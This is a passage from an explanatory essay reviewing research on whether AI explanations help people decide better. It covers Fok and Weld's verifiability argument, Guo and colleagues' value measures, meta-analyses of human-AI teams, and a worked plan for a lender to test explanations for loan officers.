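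In 17 of the 21 unsuccessful tasks, the explanation showed which inputs or words were important. These tasks include lending, pretrial detention, apartment prices and reoffending. In the middle group, people who saw explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence. The five successful tasks were mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

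The table matches the theory perfectly, which is partly a reason for caution. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the experiments' results had been published. All five successes also involve puzzles or questions whose answers people can recognise once they see them, so the table can't separate the benefit of a verifiable explanation from that of an easily checked task.

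A strict version of the rule also has exceptions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, similar past cases led to complementary performance by exposing the model's mistakes, although people could not use them to verify anyone's income. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen when an explanation reveals a serious error, but they expect it to be rare. I think their theory is a good guide to where explanations are likely to help, but less reliable as evidence that they can't help elsewhere.

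### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

Researchers often set a different goal, "appropriate reliance", which usually means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. If an officer refuses 100 applicants with the same file and the same score of 0.62, then 62 of the refusals count as appropriate reliance and 38 as too much reliance, even though the officer had no means of telling the applicants apart.

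One proposal is to grade a person's strategy for deciding when to follow the model. On this view, following the model is appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than the person. Similarly, under German company law, a director who has properly checked an expert's advice is not liable if the advice turns out to be wrong.

The expectation can rest on several kinds of information. The simplest is the model's overall record, but someone who uses only that will always defer to the same party and can't achieve complementary performance. Details of the case are more useful. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. The recommendation itself can also help. If a model rarely raises false alarms, its user can accept the alarms and check only the cases it labels safe. Fok and Weld think an explanation rarely adds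 to this information unless it lets people verify the recommendation.

Counting wrong acceptances still makes sense in an experiment that randomly assigns people to groups. Both groups then have the same share of unlucky cases, so a difference in wrong acceptances reflects how people decided.

### How much an explanation could be worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define a decision by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the value of each action in each state. They then work out how much the decision could be improved. Their benchmark is an ideal reasoner who knows how often each combination of facts occurs with each outcome and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

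Suppose again that 100 applicants have a score of 0.62, a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $1,000. Ten of the applicants missed their payments while in hospital, and only three of those ten would default. An ideal reasoner who knows only that 62 of the 100 would default refuses everyone and earns nothing. One who also knows about the hospital stays lends to those ten. Seven repay and three default, for a profit of $4,000, or $40 for each of the 100 applicants.

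Suppose that officers who see the score but no explanation lend to five of the ten, on average, and refuse everybody else. They earn $20 per applicant. Officers who also see an explanation listing all the model's inputs realise more often that the score leaves out the hospital stay, so they lend to eight of the ten and earn $32 per applicant. Guo and colleagues distinguish three values, which in this example are as follows.

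| Value | Comparison | Per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal reasoner with all the facts of the case, and one who knows only how common each outcome is | $40 − $0 = $40 |
| Human-complementary | An ideal reasoner with all the facts, and one who sees only what people decided without the explanation | $40 − $20 = $20 |
| Behavioural | People with the explanation, and people without it | $32 − $20 = $12 |

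The theoretic value depends only on the decision and the facts, so it is the same for every explanation method. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage because researchers can check whether a task leaves any room for improvement before they test a method on it. The human-complementary value is what remains after people have used their own judgement. Researchers need to show people explanations only when they measure the behavioural value.

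Researchers also calculated how much an explanation would help an ideal reasoner who saw nothing else. Their medical example used hospital records and chest X-rays, and the decision was whether to do a biopsy. The facts of the case improved the ideal result by about a quarter. On their own, similar cases helped more than LIME or SHAP, but none of the explanations added much to the doctors' decisions, which the researchers simulated by applying a fixed rule to radiology reports.

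### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a case's inputs and the prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Write $x$ for the facts of the case, $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $z$ for the explanation. Because $x$ and $\hat{y}$ fully determine $z$,

$$P(\text{default} \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = P(\text{default} \mid x, \hat{y})$$

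In the loan example, the three contributions therefore can't separate the safer applicants with a score of 0.62 from the riskier ones. By the same argument, an ideal reasoner with all of the model's inputs doesn't need the prediction either.

An explanation can therefore help only if its readers fall short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues describe two ways they might. Some people take in the facts imperfectly, like a loan officer who skims a long file and overlooks the missed payments. An explanation can help them if it is easier to use than the file. Others have the right beliefs but don't always choose the best action.

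Another, more basic difference between real officers and the ideal reasoner is that officers don't know how often each kind of applicant defaults. They would learn something new from seeing fifty similar borrowers and their outcomes, but also from a plain table of default rates, so a test of similar cases should include such a table for comparison.

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable to be useful. They argue that verifiability and usefulness coincide only when the explanation itself reveals the true state of the world. An explanation can also help people make better use of other facts. A warning that the model is unreliable contains no information about this applicant, but it may prompt the officer to reread the file, where the hospital stay is recorded.

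The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different tests. Fok and Weld ask what it takes for a person and a model together to outperform either alone, whereas the behavioural value measures only whether people do better with the explanation than without it. An explanation that people cannot verify can improve their decisions without meeting Fok and Weld's standard. For someone with a legal duty to decide, that improvement is often the relevant test, because the model cannot be left to decide alone. Fok and Weld accept that in such settings it may be enough for the person and the model together to match the model.

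### Real and random highlights

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive or negative. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
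|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words, from LIME | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Heatmap of random words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Positive or negative reviews | Four kinds, for books | 0 to +1 |
| | Four kinds, for beer | −2 to 0 |

The random heatmap highlighted words without regard to the model's reasons, yet it produced about seven-tenths of the real heatmap's ten-point improvement. The real heatmap's three-point advantage is uncertain because the two intervals overlap. If the researchers had compared the real heatmap only with no explanation, they could have credited all ten points to the model's reasons.

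Random highlights might help because coloured words make people read more carefully, or because any explanation makes them more willing to accept the prediction. Accepting more predictions raises accuracy when the model is better than the people it advises, as it can be with deceptive reviews, which people are poor at spotting. In a separate experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With a model that much better than they are, people gain by deferring more, whether or not they have good reasons to. If the model were worse than they are, deferring more would make their decisions worse.

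Explanations could add little in the sentiment task, because people could already judge the reviews fairly well and the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result. That is plausible, but they applied it to experiments whose results they already knew. A real test would be to make a prediction before the data came in.

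### What the pooled experiments show

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues describe the 370 effect sizes as studies, but one experiment can supply several effects, for instance if it tests three kinds of explanation.

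Vaccaro and colleagues combine results from different tasks by expressing each as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance, divided by the typical spread within the groups and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The next table separates the effects by whether people saw an explanation.

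| | Number of effects | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |

Neither difference between the rows is statistically significant. Showing the model's confidence also made no statistically significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and confidence, and more to the type of task, the relative ability of people and AI, and how work is divided between them.

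The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On the fake hotel reviews, where people were weaker than the AI, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI.

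This evidence counts against a large average benefit from explanations, but some may still help. The analysis groups all kinds of explanation together, so the effects of helpful and harmful ones could cancel out. Experiments with explanations may also have used different tasks and models from those without. Results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few experiments to test whether explanations work better with some types of AI than with others.

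A more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), points the other way. It found that people gained more from working with AI, compared with working alone, when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, and they plan to keep the analysis up to date automatically. These results are from the version of 26 October 2026, which covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the effects came with a measure of how the AI did alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

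Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have had other advantages. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people working alone, which can be a sign of selective publication. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

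The newer result also has limited relevance to the loan, because the analysis excludes simple predictive models. An explanation from a language model is often an argument about the task and, unlike the three contributions, may contain facts that a reader can check. The two analyses are therefore compatible. Explanations may help people more when they give reasons for an answer than when they describe how a model calculated a score.

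### Experiments with professionals

Most participants in these experiments had no professional experience of the task and no information beyond what was on the screen. A loan officer who has spoken to the applicant has more to add, so there is more room for improvement. Professionals may also have firmer beliefs, less time and more to lose from a mistake.

Two tasks in Fok and Weld's table come from professional work, fraud detection (studied by Jesus and colleagues) and sepsis treatment (studied by Sivaraman and colleagues). Both studies used feature attributions, and neither found complementary performance. Fok and Weld also cite the sepsis study among those in which explanations increased people's confidence or made the AI seem more useful, and among those in which explanations worsened people's reliance on the AI.

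Wan and colleagues' study of employment counsellors is better evidence in one respect, because the counsellors were assessing real job seekers in their normal work. Explanations that listed college education as a reason for high risk made the counsellors' assessments less accurate. This result involves one surprising reason in one model, so it shows that attributions can harm professional decisions but not that they usually do.

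In the 2024 meta-analysis, experts did not differ significantly from other participants. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other people did. Experiments with crowdworkers may therefore understate how much generative AI can help employees, although the comparison group included students as well as professionals.

In a more encouraging experiment, physical therapists assessed patients with an AI system. They reviewed its analysis of each patient and corrected it feature by feature, and the system then produced a new assessment. Together they were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the therapists alone and 87 per cent for the AI without their corrections. The therapists used what they saw to improve the model's input, and didn't have to decide whether to believe its output. A loan officer who corrects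 a clerical error and reruns the score does much the same. However, the therapists' result comes from a single experiment that tested the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

### Why satisfaction ratings don't settle the matter

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than finding out whether it improved their decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 papers, describes several earlier schemes for evaluating explanations that list satisfaction and task performance as separate measures. Separate measures are needed because an explanation can do well on one and poorly on the other.

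*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used chess puzzles to test whether explanations improve decisions. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles that involved two common tactics. When they chose a wrong move, the computer recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then solved up to five puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle rewarded speed and few moves.

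| Explanation | Score in practice | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, people who had received useful explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they said they were with the practice or the computer, or in how much they thought the computer had explained. A researcher who had only these ratings would have missed the benefit of the useful explanations.

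Shymanski and colleagues had also expected any explanation to be more satisfying than none, and their abstract presents this as a finding, but their data don't support it. Useful explanations also didn't lead to significantly better test scores than no explanations. The screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people. The researchers excluded 163 of 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, and the remaining 208 came from only 70 people. The test measured what people had learned, whereas a loan officer sees the explanation while deciding.

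The same divergence is likely in lending. An officer who refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, and so can't know whether the explanation helped. Officers are also likely to prefer explanations that confirm their view over ones that expose a problem and create extra work.

Ratings are still worth collecting because a low rating is a reason to look for a fault in the explanation's design. If officers find an explanation confusing or slow, they will probably stop reading it, and then it can't help them. However, a high rating is not evidence that the explanation leads to better decisions.

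### Testing a method on one task

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its officers decide better when they see the three contributions and the two counterfactuals. It should first define "better". With the payoffs used above, the measure is the average profit per application. The lender should also record how long each decision takes.

The next step is to estimate how much better decisions could earn. Suppose that half of the applicants have a high income and that the model's predictions match actual default rates. Lending to everyone then earns an average of $600 per applicant. Only the 3 per cent who have both missed payments and a short time in the job have a predicted risk above 0.50. Lending to them loses an average of $400 each, so refusing them adds just $12 per applicant across the whole group. Since using all the recorded facts adds only 2 per cent to earnings, explanations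 of routine applications can hardly matter. Among applicants with a score of 0.62, however, a fact such as the hospital stay was worth $40 per applicant, so the lender should concentrate the test on applications near or above its limit.

For a model with many inputs, the lender has to estimate this ceiling from past cases. If nearly every case is unique, an ideal reasoner can memorise the outcomes and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they held back.

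The lender should then let some officers decide with the score but without explanations. If these officers already achieve most of the possible gain, the lender has no reason to continue. If they don't, and the explanation method has passed the technical tests of faithfulness, the lender can randomly assign officers to groups.

| Group | What officers see besides the file |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing from the model |
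| 2 | The score |
| 3 | The score and the explanation |
| 4 | The score and a sham explanation of the same length |

The difference between groups 3 and 2 is the effect of the explanation, and the difference between groups 3 and 4 shows how much of that effect comes from the model's actual reasons. Comparing group 3 with group 1 and with the model alone tests for complementary performance. For closed files, the sham explanation can be another applicant's contributions. With live applications, that would mislead officers about real people, so an empty sentence like those in the chess study is better.

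A lender can test explanations quickly on closed files because it already knows the outcomes, but officers can't telephone those applicants and use what they learn. With live applications they can, but the outcomes take a year or more. In both cases the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a random selection of applications that it would normally refuse. At a risk of 0.62, each of these loans would lose $240 on average, so 200 of them would cost about $48,000.

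The test should have the same share of wrong predictions as normal work, or the lender should adjust for the difference. Suppose an explanation leads officers to correct 10 more of every 100 wrong predictions and to overrule 3 more of every 100 right ones. If half the predictions in the test are wrong, accuracy rises by 3.5 points. If the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, as it might be in practice, accuracy falls by 0.4 points. Reporting the results for right and wrong predictions separately makes this visible.

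Small effects need large samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

decisions. A rise from 70 to 80 per cent takes about 290, but a rise from 70 to 73 per cent takes about 3,500. With 40 applications per officer, that is nearly 90 officers in each group, and more in practice, because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another. Few lenders could run such a test alone, and a small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

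The lender can interpret the result by comparing the actual gain with the gain that was possible. If officers could have earned another $20 per applicant and the explanation brought $12, the method is working well. If it brought $1, the explanation may contain useful information that officers aren't using, and a different display or some training might help. If the sham explanation brought as much as the real one, the lender should look for a cheaper way to make officers read the file.
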